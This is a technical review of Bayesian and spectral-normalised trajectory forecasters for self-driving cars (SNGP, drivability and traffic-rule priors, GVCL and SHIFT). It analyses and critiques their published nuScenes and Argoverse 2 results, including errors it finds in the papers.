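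The proof shows that the network will not merge scenes that differ in their pixels. But the variance is informative only if scenes with unfamiliar traffic also lie farther from the training data than scenes with familiar traffic, which the proof doesn't establish. Liu and colleagues describe the guarantee as loose because it treats every direction of change in the input alike. Their stronger argument is that SNGP improved calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs in experiments on photographs and text, where surface distance and distance in meaning clearly differ. They add that other techniques, such as data augmentation (training on altered copies of the inputs), can teach a network which differences matter. In their image tests, spectral normalisation made less difference once they had added augmentation.

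A direct test for driving would check whether the variance is higher, and the forecasts worse, for road layouts that are rare or absent in the training data. Schlauch and colleagues report how accurate and how probable the forecasts were but not the variance the layer assigned to individual scenes, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

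## Teaching the model to expect cars on the road when data are scarce

The SNGP without prior starts training with no preference among the anchors, so it has to learn from recorded driving that cars rarely leave the road. Maps already show where the road is, and they cost much less than recordings of traffic. Schlauch and colleagues therefore train a second version, the SNGP with drivability prior. It learns first from maps which anchors stay on the road, then from observed paths which anchor a driver takes.

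They call the general approach probabilistic informed learning. A piece of knowledge becomes a training task with its own labels, D₁, and the posterior distribution over the weights θ after that task serves as the prior for training on observed paths, D₂. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\theta\mid D_1,D_2)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\theta)\,p(D_1\mid\theta)\,p(D_2\mid\theta)$$

where π₀ is the uninformative starting distribution. The approach suits rules that have exceptions. A hard constraint would give a car that mounts the verge a probability of zero. An informative prior makes that path less probable, and enough observations can outweigh it. The knowledge must be closely related to the forecasting task, though, and one must be able to express it as labels on the same anchors.

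### Two sets of labels

Stage one labels an anchor positive if all its points lie inside the drivable area of the scene's map, and negative otherwise. Many anchors can be positive at once, so the network predicts a separate probability for each and trains with binary cross-entropy. Stage two is ordinary CoverNet training, in which only the anchor nearest to the observed path is labeled correct. Both stages use the same images and architecture.

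Stage one has 415 labels per nuScenes scene, or 13.4 million over the full training set, while stage two has one per scene. The approach comes from an earlier paper, *Informed Priors for Knowledge Integration in Trajectory Prediction* (Schlauch, Klein and Wirth, 2022), which used every training scene for stage one even when it cut the observed paths to 10 per cent. The 2024 experiments appear to do the same, since they reduce only the "observational" data. If so, training on 1 per cent of nuScenes means using about 322 observed paths plus drivability labels for some 32,000 scenes, whereas the SNGP without the prior is trained on only the 322 scenes. Part of any benefit could then come from training on more overhead images, rather than from the drivability information in the labels.

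The drivability labels conflict slightly with the stage-two labels. An anchor can lie up to 4 metres from a path it represents, which is more than the width of a typical lane. A car may therefore stay on the road while its nearest anchor runs off it, as Schlauch and colleagues pointed out in 2022. A model that predicted only anchors that stay on the road would sometimes miss the correct one.

### The penalty and the precision update

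Stage two minimises the usual loss plus a penalty for moving away from the stage-one weights. For the output weights β_k of anchor k,

$$-\log p(y\mid x)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\beta_k-\tilde\beta_k)^\top\,\tilde\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(\beta_k-\tilde\beta_k)$$

Here β̃_k is the most probable value after stage one, and Σ̃_k⁻¹ is the precision (inverse covariance) from the Laplace approximation. The 2024 preprint, its version published at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) that year, and the 2025 successor by Manas and colleagues all have a minus sign before the quadratic term. This must be an error, because the term is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior, up to a constant, and so should be added. With a minus sign, the loss would fall without limit as the weights moved away from their stage-one values, because the quadratic term grows faster than the log loss. The result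 tables in the ECAI version match the preprint's.

The precision determines how easily the weights can move in each direction. Suppose stage one has left a precision of 26 in one direction and 1 in another. Moving the weights by 0.5 adds a penalty of 3.25 in the first direction and 0.125 in the second, before multiplication by λ. The weights therefore stay nearly fixed in the directions that stage one determined well, and the model can still adjust them in the other directions to learn about speeds and manoeuvres.

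This technique adapts elastic weight consolidation, a method for limiting catastrophic forgetting in networks that learn several tasks in turn. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on a new task overwrites weights used for an older one. Plain pretraining runs the same two stages without the penalty, so the first stage affects the second only through the starting weights.

Schlauch and colleagues compute a precision only for the last layer, to save computation. For the earlier layers they use the identity matrix, which constrains every weight equally. They argue this should suffice because features that help recognise drivable paths should also help with forecasting.

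They set both penalty weights to one divided by the effective size of the data set, without tuning. If the loss is an average over samples, as is usual, this matches the weight that Bayes' rule gives the prior. The penalties then carry 100 times as much weight, relative to the average loss, with 1 per cent of the data as with all of it.

After stage two, the precision becomes

$$\Sigma_k^{-1}\approx\gamma\,\tilde\Sigma_k^{-1}+\sum_i p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top$$

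The stage-one precision replaces the identity matrix used in the SNGP without prior. Over a long sequence of tasks, a γ below 1 gradually reduces the influence of old tasks. Schlauch and colleagues set γ to 1 because they had only two tasks.

With this update, much of the final precision could come from the maps, because scenes add most to the sum when an anchor's probability is near 0.5, which is more likely in stage one than in stage two. The variance would then be low wherever the road layout resembled a mapped scene, even if the training data included no observed driving there. That variance would be too low, since many anchors stay on the road and the map does not determine which one a driver will take.

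### From 32,000 observed paths to 322

The table gives NLL on nuScenes, averaged over five training runs. The baseline for plain pretraining is the pretrained CoverNet, which has an ordinary output layer and no penalty.

| Data | Samples | CoverNet | Pretrained CoverNet | SNGP without prior | SNGP with drivability prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32,186 | 3.47 | 3.21 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| 50% | 16,093 | 3.52 | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
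| 30% | 9,656 | 3.68 | 3.47 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| 10% | 3,219 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| 5% | 1,609 | 4.26 | 4.30 | 3.90 | 3.72 |
| 3% | 966 | 4.53 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 3.90 |
| 1% | 322 | 5.23 | 5.52 | 5.48 | 4.40 |

With at least 5 per cent of the training data, most of the improvement over CoverNet comes from the SNGP design. At 10 per cent, the design lowers NLL by 0.39 and the prior lowers it by another 0.08. At 3 and 1 per cent, SNGP without the prior is worse than CoverNet, so the whole gain comes from the prior. The prior lowers SNGP's NLL by 0.71 at 3 per cent and by 1.08 at 1 per cent, where the typical probability of the correct anchor triples from 1/240 to 1/81.

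With 322 samples for 415 anchors, at least 93 anchors are never the correct answer in training. The true number must be much higher, because common manoeuvres repeatedly match the same few anchors. Stage two can only lower the probability of an unused anchor, while stage one labels every anchor in every scene.

The drivability prior helps about as much as doubling the number of observed paths. SNGP with the prior does about as well on half the data (3.25) as SNGP without it does on all the data (3.23). With 3 per cent of the data, the version with the prior matches the score that the version without it gets with 5 per cent. With 1 per cent, it beats the score that the version without it gets with 3 per cent.

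NLL is not the only score that matters here, and the others give a different picture of the SNGP without prior:

| Data and model | Top anchor correct | Predictions on drivable area | RNK | minADE₁ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | | | | |
| CoverNet | 13.9% | 89.3% | 15.6 | 4.92 |
| Pretrained CoverNet | 15.2% | 95.7% | 11.8 | 4.60 |
| SNGP without prior | 17.0% | 91.2% | 13.3 | 4.53 |
| SNGP with drivability prior | 17.4% | 91.7% | 12.4 | 4.45 |
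| **10%** | | | | |
| CoverNet | 12.4% | 86.4% | 32.7 | 5.89 |
| Pretrained CoverNet | 10.4% | 95.5% | 24.8 | 6.09 |
| SNGP without prior | 15.7% | 88.6% | 25.2 | 5.00 |
| SNGP with drivability prior | 15.4% | 89.5% | 20.9 | 4.96 |
| **1%** | | | | |
| CoverNet | 5.4% | 81.5% | 83.2 | 8.39 |
| Pretrained CoverNet | 4.5% | 98.3% | 52.9 | 8.44 |
| SNGP without prior | 8.5% | 70.4% | 77.6 | 6.33 |
| SNGP with drivability prior | 9.9% | 79.3% | 50.2 | 5.39 |

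With 1 per cent of the training data, the SNGP without prior ranks the anchors better than CoverNet does. It picks the correct anchor more often, and its top path is on average 2 metres closer to the true path. However, its probabilities are worse. It is probably underconfident, because the variance of the logits stays high with so few samples. Its NLL of 5.48 is close to the 6.03 of a uniform forecast.

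Its NLL also varies little between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.01, against 0.10 for CoverNet), as expected of forecasts that are all nearly flat. Stage one would help with this by raising the logits of drivable anchors and reducing the variance.

At moderate data sizes, the prior barely improves the top predicted path. With 10 per cent of the data, it reduces minADE₁ by only 4 centimetres, and the top anchor is correct slightly less often. Schlauch and colleagues explain that drivability rules out many anchors but does not help to choose among the rest.

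They also argue that all the models hold up fairly well until the data become very scarce because the data sets contain many repetitive scenes, such as driving along a straight road, so averages hide failures in rare situations. Overlap among samples from the same scene probably helps too, until at 1 per cent of the data there are too few samples to cover every scene.

### Why plain pretraining fails with few observations

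As the data shrink from 100 to 1 per cent, the share of the pretrained CoverNet's predictions that stay on the road rises from 95.7 to 98.3 per cent. The share of cases in which its top anchor is correct falls from 15.2 to 4.5 per cent, and at 1 per cent of the data it is below that of plain CoverNet. Schlauch and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model's starting weights are too biased towards drivability, so that a few observations lead it to a poor solution. They write that it can do worse than CoverNet on every score except drivability, but in their table its RNK is also better than CoverNet's at every data size, and at 1 per cent it nearly equals that of the SNGP with drivability prior.

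The pretrained model retains too much of stage one, so catastrophic forgetting, the standard objection to pretraining, doesn't explain these results. A penalty that pulls the weights back towards stage one should, on its own, make the problem worse. Yet with 1 per cent of the training data, about a fifth of the predictions from the SNGP with drivability prior leave the road, slightly more than for plain CoverNet.

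Schlauch and colleagues argue that the prior shapes the whole loss surface, whereas pretraining only sets the starting point. Other differences between the models could matter as much. The model with the prior also has an SNGP output layer and spectral normalisation, which the pretrained CoverNet lacks. Their learning rates may differ too. In the 2022 experiments, tuning on the full data gave the pretrained CoverNet a quarter of plain CoverNet's learning rate (0.0002 against 0.0008), which would keep it closer to its starting weights when there are few updates. Testing an SNGP with pretraining but no penalty would separate these explanations. The 2024 experiments do not include one, so they support the combination of SNGP and prior but not the penalty in particular.

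### Argoverse 2, where pretraining does well

On Argoverse 2, the NLL values are:

| Data | Samples | CoverNet | Pretrained CoverNet | SNGP without prior | SNGP with drivability prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 161,379 | 2.73 | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 80,690 | 2.98 | 2.80 | 2.89 | 2.84 |
| 30% | 48,414 | 3.07 | 2.91 | 2.99 | 2.95 |
| 10% | 16,138 | 3.42 | 3.21 | 3.19 | 3.15 |
| 5% | 8,069 | 3.67 | 3.50 | 3.36 | 3.28 |
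| 3% | 4,841 | 3.88 | 3.73 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| 1% | 1,614 | 4.46 | 4.28 | 3.96 | 3.75 |

With all the data, the pretrained CoverNet matches the SNGP with drivability prior on NLL and beats it on RNK (7.3 against 7.7) and minADE₅ (1.76 metres against 1.82). The SNGP's top path is more accurate, with a minADE₁ of 3.51 metres against 3.60. With 50 or 30 per cent of the data, the pretrained CoverNet has the lowest NLL of the four models. A developer with this much data could reasonably choose pretraining, since it needs no change to the network.

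The SNGPs have the best NLL once the training data are cut to 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, the pretrained model has the same fault as on nuScenes. 98.7 per cent of its predictions stay on the road, but its minADE₁ is 6.52 metres, compared with 5.96 for plain CoverNet and 5.00 for the SNGP with the drivability prior.

The benefit of the prior seems to depend more on the number of observed paths than on their share of the data set. The prior lowers the SNGP's NLL by 0.05 on nuScenes and 0.04 on Argoverse 2 with about 16,000 paths, and by 0.18 and 0.21 with about 1,600. The Argoverse 2 tests include no smaller sets, so they don't cover the range below 1,000 paths, where the SNGP without the prior did worse than CoverNet.

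### The variational predecessor and its cost

The 2022 version used generalised variational continual learning (GVCL), which gives every weight in the network its own Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation. If q₁ is the distribution of the weights after stage one, stage two looks for the q₂ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_2}\bigl[\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(q_2\,\Vert\,q_1)$$

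The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL grows as q₂ moves away from q₁, so it serves the same purpose as the quadratic penalty. The number β sets the strength of this divergence term. Unlike the SNGP, GVCL also represents uncertainty about the image-processing layers. Each forecast averages the outputs of seven networks sampled from q₂.

These experiments, with three runs per model on nuScenes, include the ECE that the 2024 paper lacks:

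| Model | NLL at 100% / 50% / 10% | ECE at 100% / 50% / 10% |
|---|---|---|
| CoverNet | 3.40 / 3.72 / 4.46 | 0.05 / 0.07 / 0.06 |
| Pretrained CoverNet | 3.24 / 3.55 / 4.36 | 0.06 / 0.07 / 0.12 |
| CoverNet with off-road loss | 3.58 / 3.90 / 4.48 | 0.13 / 0.05 / 0.07 |
| Variational, no prior | 3.14 / 3.53 / 4.53 | 0.03 / 0.04 / 0.07 |
| GVCL | 2.98 / 3.20 / 3.86 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.03 |

The off-road loss trains on drivability and observed paths at the same time, and it rarely beats plain CoverNet. At 10 per cent of the data, the variational model has a worse NLL than CoverNet without the prior and a better one with it. The same is true of the SNGP at 3 and 1 per cent. The prior also more than halves the ECE at 10 per cent, which is the most direct evidence that drivability knowledge improves calibration when data are scarce.

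GVCL trained on half the data has a lower NLL than CoverNet trained on all of it. Schlauch and Klein (2025), in *Leveraging Informative Priors for Robust and Data-Efficient Motion Prediction*, report that less than half is enough. The gap at 10 per cent of the data is harder to interpret, because CoverNet scores 4.46 there in the 2022 experiments and 3.99 in the 2024 ones. The 2022 CoverNet trained for a fixed 20 passes through the data, so a smaller training set also meant fewer updates, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

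GVCL is slower to train and to run than the SNGP with drivability prior or CoverNet. With 10 per cent of nuScenes on one graphics card, training took about 120 hours for GVCL, 8 for the SNGP and 6 for CoverNet. One pass through the data takes only 1.4 times as long with GVCL as with the SNGP, so most of the difference between them comes from the number of passes. A forecast for one vehicle takes 67.2 milliseconds with GVCL, 7.0 with the SNGP and 5.6 with CoverNet. Forecasting for 20 vehicles one after another would take 1.3 seconds with GVCL and 0.14 with the SNGP.

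GVCL-Det avoids the slow forecasts by using only the mean of each weight, but training it still takes the full 120 hours. Discarding the standard deviations accounts for its high ECE at full data. In the 2024 comparison, its NLL is worse than CoverNet's with 100 per cent of the data and with 10 per cent (4.05 against 3.99), and better only with 3 per cent (4.26 against 4.53). These results contradict Schlauch and colleagues' claim that GVCL-Det and the SNGP with drivability prior "never decrease performance".

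### Later work on prior knowledge

Schlauch and Klein report that they have also applied informative priors to MultiPath, another forecaster. Manas and colleagues presented the direct successor to the 2024 model at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in June 2025. It adds traffic rules to the prior.

*TPK* (2025) builds the physics of motion into the network's layers, which guarantees that every predicted path is physically feasible. Such a hard constraint is appropriate for physics but not for rules that drivers sometimes break. *KEPT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retrieves relevant driving knowledge and adds it to the prompt of a vision-language model that predicts the car's own path.

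*DriveWAM* (2026) addresses a similar problem of retaining earlier learning. It predicts the car's own path with a network pretrained on video. When its developers dropped the video task during later training, the average error over four seconds was 1.23, worse than the 1.10 of a network trained from scratch. They therefore keep training on video alongside driving, whereas Schlauch and colleagues use a penalty on the weights. The DriveWAM developers also tested guidance from a vision-language model, updating the guidance as the scene changes. Compared with a fixed prompt, this reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.01 with 4,000 training clips and from 0.92 to 0.83 with 100,000. As with the drivability prior, the extra knowledge helped most when there was least data, but here it still clearly helped with the largest training set.

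## SHIFT: separating the two uncertainties and adding traffic rules

The SNGP with drivability prior doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and its prior covers only one rule. Manas and colleagues changed both in SHIFT (Spectral Heteroscedastic Informed Forecasting for Trajectories). Its HetSNGP output layer has a separate noise term for aleatoric uncertainty, and its prior adds stopping rules to the rule about staying on the road. It otherwise follows earlier work, with CoverNet's 415 anchors on nuScenes, a ResNet-50 with spectral normalisation, and two stages of training, first on rule labels and then on observed paths.

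### A noise term that varies with the scene

Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, introduced HetSNGP for image recognition. "Het" is short for heteroscedastic, meaning that the amount of noise depends on the input. In an SNGP, the logit of anchor k is β_k·Φ(h), where Φ(h) holds the cosine features of the scene and the weights β_k are uncertain. HetSNGP keeps this value, here called f_k, and adds noise to it:

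$$u(x)=f(x)+V(h)\,\varepsilon_R+d(h)\odot\varepsilon_K$$

The vector u contains the final logits of the K anchors, and ε_R and ε_K contain R and K independent standard Gaussian draws. A small extra layer computes the K × R matrix V and the K numbers d from the features h. The uncertainty in f is epistemic, so it shrinks as similar training scenes accumulate. The noise represents aleatoric uncertainty, and its covariance, VVᵀ + diag(d²), can be small on a straight road and large at a junction.

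The matrix V lets the noise shift the logits of many anchors together. Suppose one of its columns has a 1 for every left-turn anchor, a −1 for every right-turn anchor and a 0 for the rest. A draw of 2 for that column raises the left-turn logits by 2 and lowers the right-turn logits by 2, which multiplies the odds of a left turn over a right turn by e⁴, or about 55. Independent noise on each anchor would represent the choice between left and right poorly, because its effects on dozens of left-turn anchors would largely cancel out.

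Keeping R small saves computation. A full covariance matrix for 415 anchors has 86,320 distinct entries, while with R = 10, V and d together have 4,565. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Fortuin and colleagues found no improvement beyond R = 7.

To make a forecast, HetSNGP draws S sets of weights and noise and averages the resulting softmax outputs:

$$p_k\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\exp(u_k^{s}/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(u_j^{s}/\tau)}$$

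A softmax temperature τ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and values near 1 worked well on ImageNet. Calibration also depends on the number of draws, with an ECE on ImageNet of 0.029 for 100 draws and 0.222 for five. SHIFT takes 7.4 milliseconds per forecast, versus 5.6 for CoverNet and 7.0 for the SNGP with drivability prior, so the noise term adds little time.

Averaging the draws merges the two uncertainties into one list of probabilities. To separate them, a planner has to keep the individual draws. It could average over the noise for each draw of the weights, then apply the entropy decomposition with each draw of the weights as a separate model.

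Fortuin and colleagues report that this was the only design they found that reliably assigned each kind of uncertainty to the right term. In other designs the two terms competed, and the noise network tended to absorb most of the uncertainty. They attribute the success to adding the Gaussian-process uncertainty before the noise, but the order can't be the whole explanation, because the sum of two independent Gaussian terms is the same either way. The training procedure probably matters more. During training, HetSNGP fixes the weights at their most probable values and samples only the noise. It computes the variance of the weights from the data on the last pass, so gradient descent never directly trades one variance against the other.

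### Noise and the epistemic estimate

Modelling noise separately can improve the estimate of epistemic uncertainty because a noisy observation provides less information about the underlying pattern. In Gaussian-process regression with a prior variance of 1, for example, a single observation reduces the variance at that input to 0.09 if the noise variance is 0.1, but only to 0.5 if the noise variance is 1. A model that used the smaller noise variance everywhere would be overconfident after one observation in the noisier place. Similarly, one recording of a car turning left at a busy junction should leave the model fairly uncertain about that junction.

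The connection is looser in classification. HetSNGP computes the variance of the weights with the same formula as SNGP, using probabilities that leave out the noise, so the noise term can change that variance only indirectly, through the weights and features learned in training. The term can still stop the network from fitting every odd label. Fortuin and colleagues tested this on three concentric rings of points, each a class with a different share of wrong labels. Accuracy was 80.4 per cent for an ordinary network, 84.1 for an SNGP, 85.3 for a network with only the noise term and 86.6 for HetSNGP. The two models without a noise term had partly learned the pattern of the wrong labels.

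Traffic data differ from these rings in that an unusual example, such as an unexpected U-turn, can be a correct record of what the driver did. Discounting examples helps a model when their labels are wrong, as when an annotator confuses two dog breeds. A forecaster that discounts rare but real manoeuvres might choose its top path better and still give those manoeuvres too little probability.

The ImageNet results show a similar tension between accuracy and calibration:

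| Model | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary photographs | ECE, corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.9% | 0.033 | 0.096 |
| Noise term only | 77.1% | 0.033 | 0.111 |
| SNGP | 75.7% | 0.014 | 0.046 |
| HetSNGP | 76.9% | 0.033 | 0.085 |

HetSNGP is 1.2 percentage points more accurate than SNGP, but its ECE is more than twice as high on ordinary photographs and nearly twice as high on corrupted ones. Adding the noise term to an SNGP therefore doesn't necessarily improve calibration.

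There is also little evidence that HetSNGP recognises unfamiliar inputs outside toy problems. Its uncertainty clearly grows away from the training points in two-dimensional toy problems. But Fortuin and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used its predictive uncertainty to pick out images from other collections. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.499 for images similar to those in CIFAR-100 and 0.525 for very different ones. None of the other methods did noticeably better.

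Fortuin and colleagues ran their largest experiment on ImageNet-21k, which has 21,843 classes. Sampling weights from the posterior had made SNGP and HetSNGP underfit, so the researchers used only the most probable weights, which removed the epistemic variance. HetSNGP still beat the other models on all five unfamiliar test sets, so its advantage did not come from the Gaussian process's uncertainty.

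### From written rules to labelled anchors

SHIFT's rule labels come from short programs that a language model writes. The process, as Manas and colleagues describe it, has three steps:

1. The language model, Llama 3.3, receives a rule in plain English, together with documentation of the software functions that read nuScenes maps. It writes a Python function that checks whether a path complies with the rule.
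2. A human expert reviews the function and runs it on a sample traffic scene.
3. The approved function labels all the anchors in every training scene as compliant or not.

The model retrieves the relevant map functions before writing its program (retrieval-augmented generation). This makes it less likely to invent functions that don't exist, but Manas and colleagues still found errors. Some programs tested whether a path "crosses" or "touches" an area instead of whether it "intersects" the area. In the geometry library, a path "touches" an area only if it meets the edge without entering, so that test would miss a car driving straight through. Manas and colleagues consider such mistakes tolerable because the prior is soft, so observed driving can outweigh a wrong label.

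One of the four rules is the drivability rule from the earlier work. The other three are that vehicles should stop at red lights, yield where a sign requires it, and give way to pedestrians at crossings that are in use.

The example program they print checks the pedestrian rule. It places the anchor on the map, retrieves the outlines of the pedestrian crossings and reports a violation if the path crosses one. Unless it is given a list of the crossings in use, it checks every crossing on the map, so driving over an empty one also counts as a violation. It also ignores time, so a car that waits for a pedestrian and then drives on can get the same label as one that doesn't wait. Manas and colleagues acknowledge that their labels come from static rules, and that rules about timing, such as keeping a safe distance at a given speed, are much harder for the language model to turn into code.

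The red-light rule has a more basic problem. It applies only while the light is red, and Manas and colleagues don't explain how they determined the colour. The nuScenes data they describe include maps of drivable areas, stop lines and walkways, and boxes around road users, but they mention no record of traffic-light states. Without that record, a program would have to treat either every light as red or none, and treating every light as red would label every car that crosses on green as a violator.

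Even correct red-light labels would be hard to learn from, because the network's overhead image doesn't show the colour of a signal. It shows the drivable area, lanes, walkways, stop lines and recent tracks. At best the network could infer the colour from how other vehicles move. Manas and colleagues list as a limitation that the network learns nothing useful from a rule if its input lacks the relevant information, such as a hidden traffic sign. The stop rules may therefore mainly teach SHIFT that vehicles tend to stop near stop lines and crossings.

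The rules can enter the prior in two ways. A unified prior comes from a single training task that combines all the rules. A chained prior comes from one task per rule, with the posterior after each task serving as the prior for the next. With chaining, a rule can be added later without repeating the earlier tasks. The order of the rules wouldn't matter with exact Bayesian updating, but it may matter here because the posterior is approximate.

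As in the earlier model, a penalty then keeps the network close to its stage-one weights while it trains on observed paths. The penalty does not apply to the noise layer, because Manas and colleagues regard noise as a property of the observed data that can't be learned from the rules.

### Results with all the data

These are averages over five training runs on the full nuScenes training set:

| Model | minADE₁ (m) | minFDE₁ (m) | NLL | ECE | RNK |
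|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoverNet | 4.92 | 10.94 | 3.47 | 0.05 | 15.6 |
| SNGP without prior | 4.53 | 10.31 | 3.23 | 0.03 | 13.3 |
| SNGP with rule prior | 4.31 | 9.78 | 3.15 | 0.03 | 11.9 |
| SHIFT, unified prior | 4.15 | 9.23 | 3.15 | 0.02 | 11.5 |
| SHIFT, chained prior | 4.11 | 9.24 | 3.16 | 0.02 | 11.9 |

The SNGP with rule prior uses all four rules but lacks the noise term, so comparing it with SHIFT shows what the noise term adds. With the noise term, the top path ends 55 centimetres closer to the true position, a difference well beyond the variation between runs, but NLL doesn't change. The choice between unified and chained priors makes no clear difference.

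Manas and colleagues emphasise the improvement in ECE, but the improvement is uncertain. Both SNGPs have an ECE of 0.03 and SHIFT has 0.02, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. These values are rounded to two decimals, so the unrounded ones could be as close as 0.026 and 0.024. The gap between SHIFT and CoverNet is larger, but CoverNet's ECE of 0.05 may come from a different experiment than its other scores. Those scores match the ones Schlauch and colleagues reported in 2024 without an ECE, while their 2022 experiments gave an ECE of 0.05.

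SHIFT's advantage in ranking is also smaller than in the published comparison. Manas and colleagues list an RNK of 14.88 for GVCL-Det, the one-pass version of the earlier variational model. In the 2024 results, 14.88 is that model's accuracy in per cent, and its RNK is 11.85, equal to that of SHIFT with a chained prior. They also leave out the pretrained CoverNet, which had an RNK of 11.79. SHIFT's best RNK is 11.52, with a standard deviation of 0.45, so it doesn't clearly beat either older model at ranking anchors, though its top path is clearly more accurate than theirs.

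### What the rules add and what the noise term adds

The ablation study, which removes rules from SHIFT one set at a time, makes a fuller comparison possible when combined with the earlier SNGP results. All values are for the full training set:

| Rules in the prior | SNGP: minADE₁ / NLL / RNK | SHIFT: minADE₁ / NLL / RNK |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.53 / 3.23 / 13.25 | 4.22 / 3.19 / 12.73 |
| Drivability only | 4.45 / 3.19 / 12.44 | 4.25 / 3.20 / 12.34 |
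| Stop rules only | not tested | 4.10 / 3.17 / 12.10 |
| Drivability and stop rules | 4.31 / 3.15 / 11.93 | 4.15 / 3.15 / 11.52 |

Without any rules, SHIFT keeps 82 per cent of the full model's gain in minADE₁ over the SNGP without prior, but only half of the gain in NLL and 30 per cent of the gain in RNK. The noise term thus accounts for most of the improvement in the top path, while the rules contribute more to the ranking of the anchors.

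Once the prior includes at least the drivability rule, adding the noise term barely changes NLL but still lowers minADE₁ by 16 to 20 centimetres. This may be because the model gives less weight to unusual paths and so picks the most common one more reliably. Better tuning may also explain it, since Manas and colleagues tuned SHIFT's learning rate, its limit on the spectral norm and one of its penalty weights, whereas Schlauch and colleagues had fixed the SNGP's penalty weights without tuning.

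Two statements in the discussion of these results don't match the numbers. Manas and colleagues write that the drivability rule improves calibration by lowering NLL "from 3.19 (no rules) to 3.20", which is an increase. With drivability alone, the distances also get slightly worse, and only RNK improves. They also write that SHIFT without rules significantly outperforms both SNGPs, including the one with rules. This is true of the distances, but the SNGP with rules has better NLL (3.15 against 3.19) and RNK (11.93 against 12.73).

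The ablation results have no standard deviations, and the full model's NLL varies by 0.03 between runs, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. The safest reading is that drivability adds little to SHIFT when data are plentiful. Manas and colleagues concede that their method does not guarantee that a rule is informative about how people drive, and suggest measuring this before choosing the rules.

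### Half and a tenth of the data

Manas and colleagues summarise SHIFT as better calibrated in all scenarios, "especially in low data regimes". Without an ECE for the smaller training sets, the claim rests on NLL and RNK:

| Data and model | minADE₁ (m) | minFDE₁ (m) | NLL | RNK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | | | | |
| SNGP without prior | 4.57 | 10.40 | 3.30 | 14.6 |
| SNGP with rule prior | 4.41 | 9.95 | 3.23 | 13.1 |
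| SHIFT | 4.28 | 9.60 | 3.18 | 12.2 |
| **10%** | | | | |
| SNGP without prior | 5.00 | 11.36 | 3.60 | 25.2 |
| SNGP with rule prior | 4.69 | 10.62 | 3.47 | 17.8 |
| SHIFT | 4.60 | 10.21 | 3.45 | 17.2 |

SHIFT trained on half the data does better on every score in the table than the SNGP without prior trained on all the data. With a tenth of the data, most of the improvement comes from the rules. Adding them to the SNGP lowers NLL by 0.13, and adding the noise term lowers it by another 0.02, which is within the variation between runs. RNK falls by 7.4 places with the rules and by 0.6 with the noise term. These results support using prior knowledge when data are scarce, but they provide little evidence that a separate noise term improves the probabilities in that case.

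The stop rules seem to add information that the drivability prior lacks. With a tenth of the data, the drivability prior barely improves the SNGP's minADE₁, to 4.96 metres, and adding the stop rules lowers it to 4.69. This is probably because drivability doesn't distinguish a car that stops from one that continues along the same lane, although at 10 metres per second they can end up 60 metres apart after six seconds. The stop rules address that difference directly, even if their labels are crude.

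Part of SHIFT's advantage may also come from its learning rate, which Manas and colleagues set separately for each amount of data (0.02 for the full set, 0.0005 for half and 0.0001 for a tenth). The results for the SNGP without prior come from the 2024 experiments, where Schlauch and colleagues tuned each model only on the full set. The comparison would be fairer if both models were tuned at each amount of data.

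The smallest training set tested was 10 per cent of the data, or about 3,200 observed paths, whereas the drivability prior had lowered the SNGP's NLL most with fewer than 1,000. It remains unknown whether SHIFT's noise layer, which has no informative prior of its own, can learn from so few paths.

### The separation remains untested

Manas and colleagues say that SHIFT effectively separates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. But all their scores evaluate the final forecast, which combines the two, and they don't report either estimate separately. The appendices don't report them either; they give the training settings, pictures of predicted paths and statistics about nuScenes.

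SHIFT multiplies its epistemic part by a fixed weight of 0.1 and its aleatoric part by 0.2, "to balance" the two. The relative size of the two estimates therefore depends partly on the developers' choice of weights, and a planner would need to check each estimate against outcomes before relying on it.

The temperature of the Gaussian process's posterior, which is separate from the softmax temperature τ, controls how strongly the rule prior is weighted relative to observed driving. Manas and colleagues varied it from 5 to 45 and recommend 15 to 30, because both minADE₁ and minADE₅ became worse outside that range. NLL hardly changed, and ECE fluctuated. However, the configuration they list for SHIFT uses a temperature of 35, above the recommended range.

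The existing experiments could directly test whether the two uncertainties are separated. As the training set shrinks from 100 to 10 per cent of the data, the epistemic estimate for a given test scene should rise, while the aleatoric estimate should stay roughly constant because the drivers are the same. If the aleatoric estimate also rose, the noise layer would be capturing uncertainty that more data could remove, the failure Fortuin and colleagues saw in their other designs.

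## Training in one city and predicting in another

A model trained on a tenth of the nuScenes samples is still tested in the cities it was trained on. Training in one city and testing in another also changes the streets and the drivers. Schlauch and colleagues trained each of their models once on the Boston part of nuScenes and once on the Singapore part, then tested every version in both cities. Manas and colleagues used the same design for SHIFT.

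### Boston and Singapore

Trajectories are harder to predict in some cities than in others, so a model's error in its home city is a poor baseline for its error in a new one. The table therefore compares models on the same test city. In Singapore, the SNGP with drivability prior has a minADE₁ of 4.82 metres when trained in Boston and 4.43 metres when trained in Singapore, so training in Boston raises the error by 9 per cent. Comparing the Boston-trained model's error in Singapore with its 4.50 metres in Boston would put the increase at 7 per cent.

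| Test city and model | minADE₁ (m), trained there | minADE₁ (m), trained in the other city | NLL, trained there | NLL, trained in the other city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | | | | |
| CoverNet | 5.02 | 5.83 | 3.57 | 3.93 |
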